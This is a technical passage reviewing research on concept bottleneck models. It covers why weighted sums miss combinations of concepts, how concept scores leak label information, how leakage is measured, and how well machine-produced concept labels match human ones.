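To get both true claims right, b + w₁ + w₂ and b − w₁ − w₂ must both be positive, so their sum, 2b, must be positive. To get both false claims right, b + w₁ − w₂ and b − w₁ + w₂ must both be zero or less, so their sum, also 2b, must be zero or less. These conditions contradict each other, so no choice of b, w₁ and w₂ gets all four cases right. It is possible to get three right. With b = −1 and both weights at 1, the sum is positive only for Merkel in 2020, and the only mistake is Scholz in 2022.

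Low accuracy alone doesn't reveal whether the list or the sum is at fault. A developer can find out by fitting a flexible label predictor, such as a small neural network, to the same concept values and splitting the gap in two:

gap = (end-to-end − flexible f) + (flexible f − weighted sum)

The first bracket is the accuracy lost because the concept values lack information, either because the list of concepts is incomplete or because the values are wrong. The second is the accuracy lost because the weighted sum ignores combinations of concepts. For TBM on fake news, the first bracket may well be larger, since GPT-4 and human raters often disagreed about the concept values. With only a few hundred texts, though, a flexible predictor may overfit, which would make the second bracket look smaller than it is.

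### Remedies and what they cost

A developer can keep the weighted sum and add the missing combination as another concept. In the chancellor example, the product a × d is +1 for both true claims and −1 for both false ones, so with this term the sum can classify all four correctly. But this concept means "the article names the person who held the office at the time", which is the label itself. Also, 30 concepts form 435 possible pairs, and a person would not read a sum with a few hundred more terms.

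A decision tree handles combinations of concepts without adding new ones. It checks the year, then the name, and gives the right answer for all four articles. Ludan and colleagues mention trees as a possible replacement for TBM's weighted sum. A tree this small is as easy to read as a sum, but if ten yes-or-no concepts can each reverse the answer, the tree needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 endpoints.

A neural network can learn such patterns more compactly, but nobody can follow its final step. *Linearly-Interpretable Concept Embedding Models for Text Analysis* lists this as a limitation of concept bottlenecks with nonlinear label predictors. L-ICEM is a compromise. Because it has a separate equation for each text, it could give Merkel's name a positive weight in 2020 and a negative one in 2022, but the weights come from unnamed vectors.

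Distillation leaves the label predictor as simple as before and changes how it learns. Tapli and colleagues use it in CBM-Suite, their collection of methods for image classification. The teacher is a linear probe on the same vision network, not a fully trained end-to-end model. For a photograph of a husky, the label is just "husky", while the teacher might give husky 70% and malamute 25%. The final layer of the bottleneck learns from both by minimising

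α × (error on the label + penalty on the weights) + β × (difference from the teacher's output)

| Accuracy | Without teacher | With teacher | Linear probe | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 82.27% | 85.47% | 91.30% | 9.0 | 5.8 |
| Places365 (types of scene) | 33.64% | 35.44% | 47.33% | 13.7 | 11.9 |

Distillation from the teacher closes about a third of the gap on ImageNet100 and an eighth on Places365. It can't do much more because it changes only the weights of the last layer, which still computes a weighted sum of the same concept values. Better weights may also make more use of leakage, and Tapli and colleagues say the distilled models still need to be tested for it.

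CBM-Suite does contain a nonlinear step, but it lies in the concept predictor and doesn't help with combinations. Its purpose is to make the gap mean something. In several recent image bottlenecks, a matrix A turns the image vector v into concept values, and a matrix B turns those into class scores. Two matrices in a row are equivalent to a single one:

B(Av) = (BA)v

With enough concepts, a concept bottleneck model can reproduce a linear probe whatever the concepts are called. Such models exceeded 85% accuracy on ImageNet100 even when their concepts were random strings or Roman law terms. After Tapli and colleagues added a nonlinear step, random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 points. The step also lowers accuracy somewhat with sensible concepts, so a model without it can have a smaller accuracy gap but a worse explanation.

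The quality of the concept scores can matter more than any of these remedies. CBM-Suite's concept predictor is trained to reproduce the scores of a vision-language model. With a ResNet-50 vision network on ImageNet100, the gap to the linear probe is 5.7 points when the scores come from SAIL and 1.2 points when they come from Google's SigLIP. With a stronger vision network, the gaps are 3.0 and 0.4 points. The last layer is a weighted sum in every case, so a shortage of named concepts or a failure to combine them doesn't explain the difference well. SigLIP may recognise the concepts more accurately, or its scores may contain more information about the classes than the concept names suggest.

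## Concept scores that carry more than their names say

Leakage means that a predicted concept value carries information about the label beyond what the true value carries. It can narrow the accuracy gap, as better concept recognition does, but it makes the explanation worse.

Researchers define leakage with mutual information. I(A; B) is the number of bits that knowing A reveals about B on average. It is 0 if the two are unrelated, and 1 if A settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes the condition for leakage as

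I(predicted concept; label) > I(true concept; label)

Some papers use the word "leak" more loosely. Ludan and colleagues found that 15% of TBM's concepts leaked, meaning that they restate the label, as "Overall Restaurant Quality" does. The true value of such a concept already reveals the label, so the two sides of the inequality can be equal. dCluB's clues that state the answer have the same fault. A side channel is different because the extra information reaches the label predictor without passing through the concept values, which may themselves carry nothing extra.

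A person can spot a concept that restates the label by reading the list of concepts, and can spot a side channel by studying the design. Leakage is harder to spot because it can occur even when the names are sensible, the design is sound and every concept value is correct.

### Two accurate concepts that reveal an unrelated label

Suppose a model has to decide whether a restaurant review is positive. Its only concepts are "mentions service" and "mentions staff", which in this invented dataset are true of exactly the same reviews. Half the positive reviews mention service, and so do half the negative ones, so the true values are useless for predicting the label. The concept predictor produces these scores:

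| Review | Mentions service and staff? | Score for "mentions service" | Score for "mentions staff" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Yes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Negative | Yes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Positive | No | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Negative | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Every score rounds to the correct value, so both concepts are 100% accurate. But the sum

10 × (score for service) − 10 × (score for staff)

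is 1 for every positive review and 0 for every negative one. With a cut-off at 0.5, the model classifies all the reviews correctly from two concepts that have nothing to do with the label.

The true value of "mentions service" carries 0 bits about the label, but its score carries 1 bit, because each of its four values occurs with only one label. The scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 alternate between negative and positive reviews, so a cut-off on this score alone gets at most three of the four right. A weighted sum can get all four right only if it also includes the score for "mentions staff", which carries 0 bits about the label. Subtracting that redundant score from the "mentions service" score cancels the part that reflects the concept and leaves the part that reflects the label.

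A reader of the weights would conclude that mentioning the service counts strongly in a restaurant's favour and mentioning the staff counts just as strongly against it. Correcting a score can also make the model wrong. If a person confirms that a negative review mentions the service and changes the service score from 0.8 to 1, the sum rises from 0 to 2 and the model classifies the review as positive. Rounding both scores removes the leak but lowers accuracy to 50%.

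### How the extra information gets in

A concept score can leak even if the concept predictor has never been trained on the label. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, using four clusters of points in a plane. The concept was whether a point was in either of the upper two clusters. The label was unrelated to the concept and alternated from the lowest cluster to the highest, as in the table above.

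A small network learned only the concept. Its soft score depended on a point's distance from the dividing line, and the two clusters on each side were at different distances. The soft score therefore also indicated the point's cluster, and therefore its label. A simple classifier predicted the label with 85.6% accuracy from the soft scores and 49.5% from the rounded scores.

Lockhart and colleagues also repeated an earlier experiment on handwritten digits, in which the only concepts were "is a 3" and "is a 4" and the task was to tell odd digits from even. They removed every 3 and 4 from the data, so both concepts were always false. The soft scores still gave 67.3% accuracy, compared with 50.5% after rounding. A 9 presumably looks slightly more like a 4 than a 1 does, and the soft scores preserve such resemblances.

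Joint training encourages leakage, because leaked information that helps predict the label reduces the training error. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained models on a task where the label is "yes" if at least one of two concepts is true. When training put little weight on concept errors (λ = 0.01), the scores for the first concept were distributed more like the label than like the concept.

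They name four main causes of leakage: weak concept supervision, concept representations that can hold too much information, an incomplete list of concepts, and a label predictor of the wrong form. The last two also cause the accuracy gap. If the list omits something important, or if a weighted sum can't express the right combination, a jointly trained model can recover the lost accuracy by leaking. A small gap on a task with a plainly inadequate list is therefore a reason to suspect leakage.

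### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues propose two scores. The concepts-task leakage score measures how much more information the predicted concepts contain about the label than the true concepts do. The interconcept leakage score measures how much more information they contain about other concepts. Suppose good food and good service are unrelated, but a model scores good food at 0.9 when the service was also good and at 0.7 when it wasn't. The food score then contains information about the service that the true value for food doesn't. They report that their scores strongly predict how models behave when people correct concepts, and do so better than earlier measures.

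Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, consider all the concepts together:

leakage = H(label | true concepts) − H(label | true and predicted concepts)

H is the remaining uncertainty about the label, in bits. In the example of the two accurate concepts, H is 1 bit given the true values and 0 bits once the scores are added, so the leakage is 1 bit. A food score that only reveals the service does not add to this measure if service is on the list, because the true value for service is already known.

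In practice, two classifiers estimate the two uncertainties, so the result depends on how good the classifiers are. Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on synthetic data with controlled amounts of leakage. The estimates generally rose and fell with the true amount, but some were negative, which is impossible for a real quantity of information. The measure is therefore better for comparing models than for giving an exact number of bits.

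LEAK, a score that Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, developed for image classification, avoids estimating information. It takes four steps:

1. The program sorts the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first.
2. It trains a linear classifier on the true value of the first concept and another on the predicted value, then repeats this with the first two concepts, the first three, and so on.
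3. Each time, it records how much better the predicted values do, counting a negative difference as zero.
4. It averages these differences and divides by the largest average possible, so that the score runs from 0 to 1.

The weakest concepts should be nearly useless, so good predictions from them suggest a leak. In the restaurant example, which uses accuracy instead of Debole and colleagues' F1 score, the true values always give 50%. The predicted values give up to 75% for "mentions service" alone and 100% for both concepts. The differences are 25 and 50 points, which average 37.5, and dividing by the maximum of 50 gives a LEAK score of 0.75. The program's order is arbitrary because the two concepts are equally unrelated to the label, but putting "mentions staff" first would change the differences to 0 and 50 and the score to 0.5.

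All these measures need the true concept values, so mistakes in the annotations distort their results. If annotators mark the wing colour at random, the "true" values carry too little information about the species, and a model that does not leak appears to leak.

### Robots and Sudoku boards with known concepts

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) avoid annotation mistakes by generating the data themselves. They reviewed 123 papers on concept bottlenecks and found problems such as noisy, missing or subjective concept labels in the ten most popular datasets. Bird photographs appear in 72 of the papers, while CEBaB, the only text dataset among the ten, appears in four.

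In one of the researchers' two benchmarks, a model sorts fictional robots into Glorps and Drents. Nine body features with two options each, such as a square or round head, define each robot, and a rule the researchers choose determines its type. They can make a concept rare, blur it, add errors to its labels or leave it off the list of concepts. They can also present the same robots as images, tables or written descriptions.

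When the rule that determines the labels is known, we can prove that a model leaks. Suppose a robot is a Glorp if it has a square head and pointy feet, and a Drent otherwise. Each feature occurs independently in half the robots, and the model's only concept is whether the head is square. All round-headed robots are Drents, and half of the square-headed ones are Glorps, so a label predictor given the true head shape can be at most 75% accurate. If the model reaches 90% on a large test, the extra 15 points must come from information about the feet in the head score.

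In the other benchmark, the task is to classify handwritten Sudoku boards as valid or invalid. The 27 concepts are whether each row, column and block contains every digit once. A board is valid if and only if all 27 are true, so a model that predicts them accurately can classify boards without leakage. But if the model misjudges each concept 1% of the time, independently, it rejects 1 − 0.99²⁷ ≈ 24% of valid boards.

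Skirzyński and colleagues also measure how much work such a model saves. The model answers when it is confident, and a person checks selected concepts when it isn't:

work saved = share of boards the model decides − average share of concepts a person checks

If the model ends up deciding 40% of boards and a person checks an average of 2 of the 27 concepts per board, the work saved is 0.40 − 2/27 ≈ 0.33. A leaking model could do badly on this measure despite high initial accuracy, because correcting its concepts may not help.

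### Where the accuracy on bird photographs comes from

Koh and colleagues' joint bottleneck identified about 80% of the birds in the CUB dataset. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) tested how much of such accuracy the concepts can explain by training several classifiers on the human concept annotations without the photographs. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, compared with 0.5% for guessing.

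These annotations describe individual photographs, each labelled by one crowdworker. They match the labels Koh and colleagues gave to whole species on only about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. For instance, a crow's legs may be hidden in a photograph, but the species-level label still gives their colour. Models often score about 95% on the species-level labels, which is possible only if they predict features the annotator didn't see.

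Species-level labels also give each species its own combination of concepts. A model could therefore identify the species first and then fill in the matching concepts with perfect accuracy, without examining individual features such as the wings. Whether this counts as leakage depends on which labels are treated as true. The species-level labels together determine the species completely, so if they are the true ones, concept scores cannot carry any more information about the species than the labels do. If the labels for individual photographs are the true ones, most of the accuracy goes beyond what the concepts support.

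Saralajew and colleagues next tested how much of a model's accuracy a new classifier could recover from the model's concept scores. They compared a joint bottleneck with a concept embedding model, which uses a vector for each concept, as L-ICEM does for text.

| Model | Labels used in training | Model's own accuracy | From soft scores | From rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | Photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
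| Concept embedding model | Photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Joint bottleneck | Species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embedding model | Species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |

With photograph-level labels, 15 points of the concept embedding model's accuracy come from information in its vectors that is missing from the scores a user would see. The same kind of classifier reaches 68.6% accuracy when given the vectors.

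For the joint bottleneck, even the rounded scores give 52.1% accuracy, compared with 37.5% from the human annotations. Rounded scores can exceed the annotations because a model's mistakes can follow a pattern. If it marks every crow's legs as black, even when they are out of sight, its errors help identify crows. Some of the difference may also be legitimate, since a model trained on thousands of photographs can average out the annotators' mistakes. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37% as the middle of a plausible range instead of a strict limit.

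They then varied the design to find where the extra information enters, and the size of the image patch each concept score could draw on mattered most. In this test, the concept predictor learned from species-level labels with no training on the species themselves.

| Area available to each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72.1% |
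| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Adding joint training to the 33-pixel model raised species accuracy from 42.8% to 55.0% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. Training the concept scores to predict the species label evidently made them less faithful to the concepts they are named after.

Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the class information comes from outside the local patch, and that the restricted model carries about as much class information as the annotations. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is less certain because smaller patches also make the concepts harder to recognise, so some of the lost accuracy reflects worse concept values. Comparing 42.8% with 37.5% also mixes the two sets of labels. When trained on photograph-level labels, the restricted model supports only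 25.2% accuracy.

Small patches also showed which part of the bird a score was based on. With species-level labels, scores for head concepts peaked near the head 80% of the time, but scores for body concepts peaked near the body only 18% of the time. Scores for the body, wings and tail were often based on the head, which identifies the species well. With photograph-level labels, the body figure rose to 46% and the head figure fell to 59%, but tails and legs stayed below 10%.

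When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to, the concept embedding model's score for that concept fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. A user would have had little idea from the scores why the prediction changed.

Poor grounding doesn't always involve leakage. When NS-VQA inferred shape from colour, its shape values were accurate on the original colours and contained no information beyond the true shapes, so a leakage measure would have revealed no problem until the colours changed.

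### What rounding removes

The simplest remedy for leakage is to round each concept score to a hard yes or no. This removes the fine differences between scores that the restaurant example relies on, and on Lockhart and colleagues' data points it brought accuracy down to chance, as it should. On the birds, both the loss of accuracy and the reduction in leakage depend on the labels. Rounding lowered the accuracy attainable from the joint bottleneck's scores by 5.1 points with photograph-level labels, but by only 0.6 with species-level labels, where the pattern of yes and no values still identifies the species.

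Rounding concept scores also discards justified uncertainty. In another of Lockhart and colleagues' datasets, the points of one class lay where the two values of the concept overlapped, so uncertainty about the concept was evidence for that class. Accuracy was 99.7% with soft scores and 51.9% with hard values.

They propose a compromise, Monte-Carlo dropout. The concept predictor runs many times with random neurons switched off, each result is rounded, and the label predictor receives the average. If 60 of 100 runs say "yes", the value is 0.6. This restored accuracy to 95.2% on the overlapping points and left it at 49.7% on those where the concept should be useless. On a third dataset, where only slight uncertainty revealed the class, accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 48.6% for plain rounding and 99.5% for soft scores.

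Contrary to what Lockhart and colleagues say, these averages do contain leaked information by the mutual-information definition, because the model's uncertainty about a concept gives information about the label that the concept's true value doesn't. This is a milder form of leakage, though, because a user can understand that the model is unsure whether a concept applies.

### Whether leakage should be eliminated

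*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that concept scores can carry extra information because of the training objective. Training rewards a score for containing its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. In principle, the score could encode the entire input and still predict the concept perfectly. More annotations or higher concept accuracy wouldn't change this.

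The title goes too far, since the label still depends on the input only through the scores, and hard values do limit what those can carry. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge the latter but consider it an ad hoc solution. Their own remedy adds a penalty for anything in a score that its true concept value can't account for. For yes-or-no concepts, training minimises

(error on the label) + β × (error on the concepts) + γ × (squared distance of the scores from their targets)

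Each score has a target of +3 if the concept is true and −3 if it is false. The model also adds random noise to each score, with a standard deviation of 1. In the restaurant example, scores of 0.9 and 0.8 correspond to about 2.2 and 1.4 on this unbounded scale. The penalty pulls both towards +3, and the noise is larger than the difference between them, so the label predictor can no longer rely on that difference. Corrections also become simpler, because +3 now means "yes".

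If the penalty worked perfectly, the label predictor would get no information beyond the true concept values, so an incomplete concept list would limit its accuracy. The penalty also depends on the annotations being correct. With species-level bird labels, if a species has black legs, the penalty would pull the score for that concept towards +3 even when the legs are hidden.

Espinosa Zarlenga assumes that the concept list is incomplete, since developers seldom know every relevant concept in advance or have the money to annotate them all. A model that has to recognise reptiles without the concept "scales" can succeed only if the missing information reaches the label predictor some other way. If developers forbid this leakage, they get a less accurate model whose explanation is still incomplete, and users may prefer an opaque model.

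The proposal is to allow "benign" leakage, which is extra information that makes up for what the concept list lacks and stays separate from the part of the representation that a person changes when correcting a concept. To encourage both properties, training adds a penalty for wrong labels when all the concepts are set to their true values. The model then has to use corrections, and storing the concepts a second time elsewhere has no benefit.

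Espinosa Zarlenga tested this with two models on the birds, using 22 of the 112 concepts. One model received 500 unnamed numbers alongside the concepts, and the other was trained independently to keep leakage low.

| Measure | With 500 unnamed numbers | Independent bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept recognition (AUC, maximum 100) | 93.7 | 93.9 |

The model with the unnamed numbers also improved overall as the program replaced predicted concepts with true ones. For each species, the five concepts it weighted most heavily included an average of 4.3 of the independent bottleneck's top five. Two independent bottlenecks trained from different starting points shared 4.5, while a leaky model without the new penalty shared only 2.0 with the independent one. The penalty therefore seems to make a model use its named concepts in much the same way as an independent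 bottleneck.

This is good evidence that extra information need not ruin corrections, but weaker evidence for leakage in named scores, because the 500 numbers are a side channel. The concepts don't explain the gap of almost 26 accuracy points between the two models. Similar top weights don't show how much the hundreds of smaller weights contribute together. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial and argues that a partial explanation is still useful.

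An example from Parisini and colleagues shows where the two positions conflict. A model recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy, such as tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the score for tumour grade also contains hidden signs of spread, a doctor who corrects the grade changes those too. Both sides would object to this. Espinosa Zarlenga would put the signs of spread in a separate component and keep the accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues would remove them from the concept scores, making the recommendation less accurate but easier to trace.

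A separate component seems better when accuracy matters most and the model shows how much of each decision came from that component. It doesn't suit cases where someone must justify the whole decision from the stated concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga also leaves open whether leaked information makes models less reliable when the data change, or more likely to use unfair cues.

### Leakage in text and question answering

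These leakage experiments use images, synthetic numbers or points in a plane. For text classification, the closest thing to a measurement is the 3.6 points of accuracy that CB-LLM gains from its class-label correction, but the correction also repairs some wrong scores, so leakage may not account for the whole gain. A less direct sign of leakage is that CT-CBM's accuracy on AG News held up even when it recognised its concepts much less reliably.

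TBM should leak less, because it uses hard values and GPT-4 isn't trained on the labels. But GPT-4 is given the whole review when it scores each concept. If an enthusiastic review doesn't mention the ambiance and GPT-4 still marks the ambiance as positive, that value reflects the reviewer's general mood. To test for this, a researcher could fit one weighted sum to CEBaB's human concept labels and another to GPT-4's values for the same four concepts. If GPT-4's values predicted the rating better, leakage would be a likely explanation. The written robot descriptions would allow a stricter test, because their true concept values are known exactly.

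Like the concept embedding model, L-ICEM uses vectors, so it may also base part of its decisions on information missing from its visible scores. The gap of 7 to 15 points on the birds is a reason to run the same test on text, but the result could differ because L-ICEM uses its vectors only to set the weights and the bias, whereas the concept embedding model passes its vectors directly to the label predictor.

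GQA's scene graphs give the true concept values for question answering. Li and colleagues' system does far better with these values than with its own concept scores, so the scores clearly lose a lot of information. They could still leak information beyond the named concepts, because detection errors may reduce accuracy far more than leakage raises it. Rounding the 1,935 scores would be a poor test for leakage, because it would also remove useful information about the weak detector's uncertainty.

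Written clues are even harder to test, because free text has no fixed list of true values to compare it with. A clue writer can also leak its answer through the details it chooses to mention. In dCluB's example of people in front of a brick wall, every clue about the wall may be true. But if BLIP-2 tends to mention walls after it has recognised an outdoor scene, mentioning the wall reveals that conclusion, and a judge trained on such clues could learn the pattern. This is less likely in dCluB because Llama wasn't trained on the clues. To check, a researcher could have a person or another model describe the same details without knowing the question, then compare how well a judge answers from each set of clues.

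## Wrong concept values and whether people can correct them

A person who reads a model's concept values can correct some kinds of error but not others. The simplest kind is a wrong value. In one restaurant review from Tan and colleagues' data, a customer praises a Las Vegas bakery but warns of "a huge line" around lunchtime at weekends, and the model marks the waiting time as "unknown". *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same error with an image in which the model misses a bird's striped chest. Anyone who reads the review or looks at the image can correct these values.

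A model can also get a concept value right by using the wrong part of the input, which is a failure of grounding. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a labelling model that reports a boat whenever it detects the texture of water. For a photograph of a harbour the value is correct, so a person has nothing to fix. The error only becomes visible when the model reports a boat on an empty lake. In text, a model might mark a restaurant's food as good because of a sentence praising the staff. If the reviewer loved both, the value is correct, and nobody would notice the error until a review praised one and criticised the other.

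To test whether a model bases a concept's value on the relevant words in a text, a researcher has to change the evidence for one concept and leave the rest alone. CEBaB's rewritten reviews are well suited to this. If the model's value for service shifts when only the remarks about food have changed, it depends partly on those remarks.

Finally, a concept's name may not match what the model responds to. In the gated-adapter model for news, the dimension named "Politics" responded to sport. Debole and colleagues found "Loud, rasping voice" and "Song is a trill" among the concepts that language models had written for bird photographs. A photograph contains no sound, so a score with such a name must respond to something visible. A birdwatcher who knows that the species has a loud voice still doesn't know what number to enter for that visible feature.

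### How well machine labels match human ones

Many recent systems learn their concepts from labels that another model produced, so they can repeat that model's mistakes. For text, Tan and colleagues checked ChatGPT's labels against human ones on 5,113 restaurant reviews and 200 film reviews. The last column shows the accuracy of always choosing the most common human label.

| Concept | ChatGPT correct | Most common human label | Correct if always given |
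|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 77.9% | Positive | 40.8% |
| Service | 78.7% | Unknown | 48.2% |
| Ambiance | 69.2% | Unknown | 65.2% |
| Noise | 77.7% | Unknown | 78.7% |
| Acting | 73.0% | Negative | 38.0% |
| Storyline | 64.0% | Negative | 40.0% |
| Emotional arousal | 60.5% | Negative | 37.0% |
| Cinematography | 66.5% | Negative | 59.0% |

ChatGPT's labels for food and service are useful, though about one in five is wrong. Its labels for noise are slightly worse than always answering "unknown". On restaurant reviews, GPT-4's scores in TBM matched people's answers more often than ChatGPT's labels did, perhaps because TBM's prompts define each answer.

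For images, Debole and colleagues compared labels from three vision-language models with reference labels. CLIP measures the similarity between an image and a phrase, Grounding DINO draws boxes around whatever matches a phrase, and a small version of LLaVA answers yes-or-no questions. They measured precision (the share of a model's labels that are right) and recall (the share of true labels it finds), averaged over the concepts.

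On the CUB bird photographs, Grounding DINO reached a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the best model was LLaVA, with a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.67. On Shapes3d, a set of computer-generated pictures of coloured solids, no model had a precision above 0.32, even though the concepts are as simple as "red wall". Debole and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included few images like these. They add that larger models might label better but would need much more computing power.

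The bird result is surprisingly good, given that CUB's species-level labels include features hidden in some photographs.

### Right answers from wrong concept values

Debole and colleagues then trained concept bottlenecks on these labels and on the reference labels, using the same list of concepts each time. The table shows results for three of the five methods they tested. The label score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1, and leakage is their LEAK score.

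| Dataset | Source of concept labels | Label score | Concept score | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | Reference labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Shapes3d | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Shapes3d | Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| CelebA | Reference labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| CelebA | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| CUB | Reference labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
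| CUB | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| CUB | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

Debole and colleagues describe the concept score as the area under a ROC curve, but guessing would give 0.5 on that measure, and many of their values are far lower. The scores are probably a different measure, such as the area under a precision-recall curve, but they can still be used to rank the models.

On CelebA, where the task is to predict a celebrity's gender from 39 other properties, the CLIP-trained model gives more accurate answers than the one trained on human labels, although its concept values are much worse. On the bird dataset, the CLIP-trained model almost matches the reference model's label score, although its concept score is 0.25. A user who checked only these models' answers would not know that the concept values given as reasons were mostly wrong.

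The abstract of the study states that concept accuracy and concept quality "are not strongly correlated". The measurements support this only in part. Besides leakage, Debole and colleagues use two measures of quality. Disentanglement is high when each predicted concept helps to predict only one true concept. For predicted concept i it is

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ logₖ Pᵢⱼ

where k is the number of concepts and Pᵢⱼ is the share of the prediction's usefulness that concerns true concept j. With four concepts, a "bangs" score that is useful only for predicting bangs gets 1. If half of its usefulness concerns hair colour, it gets 0.5. Impurity measures whether the predicted concepts reveal more or less about one another than the true concepts do, as when a model infers a beard from a bald head.

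Across 75 trained models, concept accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with disentanglement and −0.76 with impurity, so models with accurate concepts usually did well on these measures too. Leakage was related to neither measure, but it rose with label accuracy, with a correlation of 0.64. Accurate labels are therefore poor evidence of good concepts. The 75 models are five repeats of 15 combinations of method and dataset, so the correlations rest on fewer than 75 independent cases.

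Schmalwasser and colleagues examine the same problem in post-hoc concept bottlenecks. A developer builds one by freezing a finished network and training a small layer to turn its internal state into concept values. Schmalwasser and colleagues call these values faithful if they match the true concepts. The word usually means that the model computes its decision from the values, which it can do even when they misdescribe the image.

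The test uses synthetic pictures of objects, such as a red striped square, sorted into 36 classes. Shape, colour and texture determine the class, so the true rule could replace the trained label predictor. The rule gives the right class whenever the concept values are right.

| How the concept layer learned | Concept values correct | Accuracy with trained label predictor | Accuracy with true rule |
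|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained label predictor is almost perfect in every row because it learns to decode whatever the concept layer produces. With Grounding DINO's labels, the true rule does little better than guessing, although 85% of the concept values are correct. Grounding DINO rarely detected these concepts. Most concepts are absent from any one picture, so a model that nearly always predicts "absent" can be right most of the time and still provide almost no information for classification.

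Bad labels don't always produce bad concepts, as the row with random errors shows. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, a picture with stripes still has a 75% chance of being labelled "striped", and one without stripes has a 25% chance. The concept layer learns values near 0.75 and 0.25, which round to the right answers. Consistent mistakes don't cancel out. If the labelling model labels every picture of water "boat", the concept layer learns to detect water instead of boats.

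Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore suggest ranking labelling models by how strongly their errors correlate with the network's internal activations. Grounding DINO ranks best, averaging 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. But its labels led to by far the worst result with the true rule, so this ranking is a poor guide by itself.

Their check for unfamiliar data looks more useful. A developer trains a simple classifier to distinguish the data used for learning the concepts from the data of the actual task. If its error rate is ε, the estimated divergence is

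2 × (1 − 2ε)

The estimate is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. Across pairs of the four synthetic collections, it had a correlation above 0.9 with the drop in concept accuracy, and it requires no concept labels for the new task. The same check could be run on text, for example before applying a "polite staff" concept learned from hotel reviews to restaurant reviews.

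### Attaching uncertainty to concept labels

*Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) presents a method meant to filter out unreliable labels with a statistical guarantee. Li and Huai tested it only on image classification. GPT-3 lists concepts for each class, and Grounding DINO searches each training image for the concepts listed for its class and gives each match a confidence score. The method keeps matches with a confidence of at least 1 − λ.

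It chooses λ using held-out images and three losses. The first is low when the kept concepts resemble the image strongly compared with the concepts of other classes, the second when they cover the full list for the class, and the third when they differ from one another. For each loss, the developer sets a limit α, and the program looks for the smallest λ at which

average loss on N held-out images ≤ α − (1 − α) / N

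With a limit of 0.2 and 1,000 held-out images, the average loss must be at most 0.1992, a small margin that allows for the finite sample. The program then uses the largest of the three λ values, which keeps the expected loss on similar new images within every limit.

The guarantee doesn't ensure that the concepts are true. None of the three losses compares a concept with a human label, and adding a concept, true or false, never raises them. In one example, the filter removes "yellow eyes" as an incorrect description of a bird, but keeping it would not have broken the guarantee. Searching only for the concepts of the correct class also builds the class label into the concept labels, much like the correction step in CB-LLM.

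The user doesn't see the uncertainty, because the kept labels become a plain yes and the rest a no. For concepts with few reliable examples, the program creates more by pasting patches that show the concept into other training images. Accuracy on the birds is 75.5%, compared with 74.4% for the best earlier method tested. On the hardest species it is 25.0% instead of 20.0%, but this gain disappears without the pasted patches.

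### Correcting one value

Suppose a model uses yes-or-no concepts to judge whether an email is fraudulent, with these invented weights:

score = −1.5 + 1.4 × (time pressure) + 1.0 × (problem alert) + 0.9 × (attachment to open) − 0.8 × (operational tone)

A score above 0 means "fraudulent". An email in the flat tone of an IT department reports a problem with the reader's account and tells them to open the attached form before midnight. The model detects everything except the deadline:

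−1.5 + 1.0 + 0.9 − 0.8 = −0.4

The model therefore classifies the email as legitimate. If the reader changes time pressure from 0 to 1, the score becomes −0.4 + 1.4 = 1.0, and the model classifies the email as fraud. With logistic regression, the probability of fraud rises from 40% to 73%.

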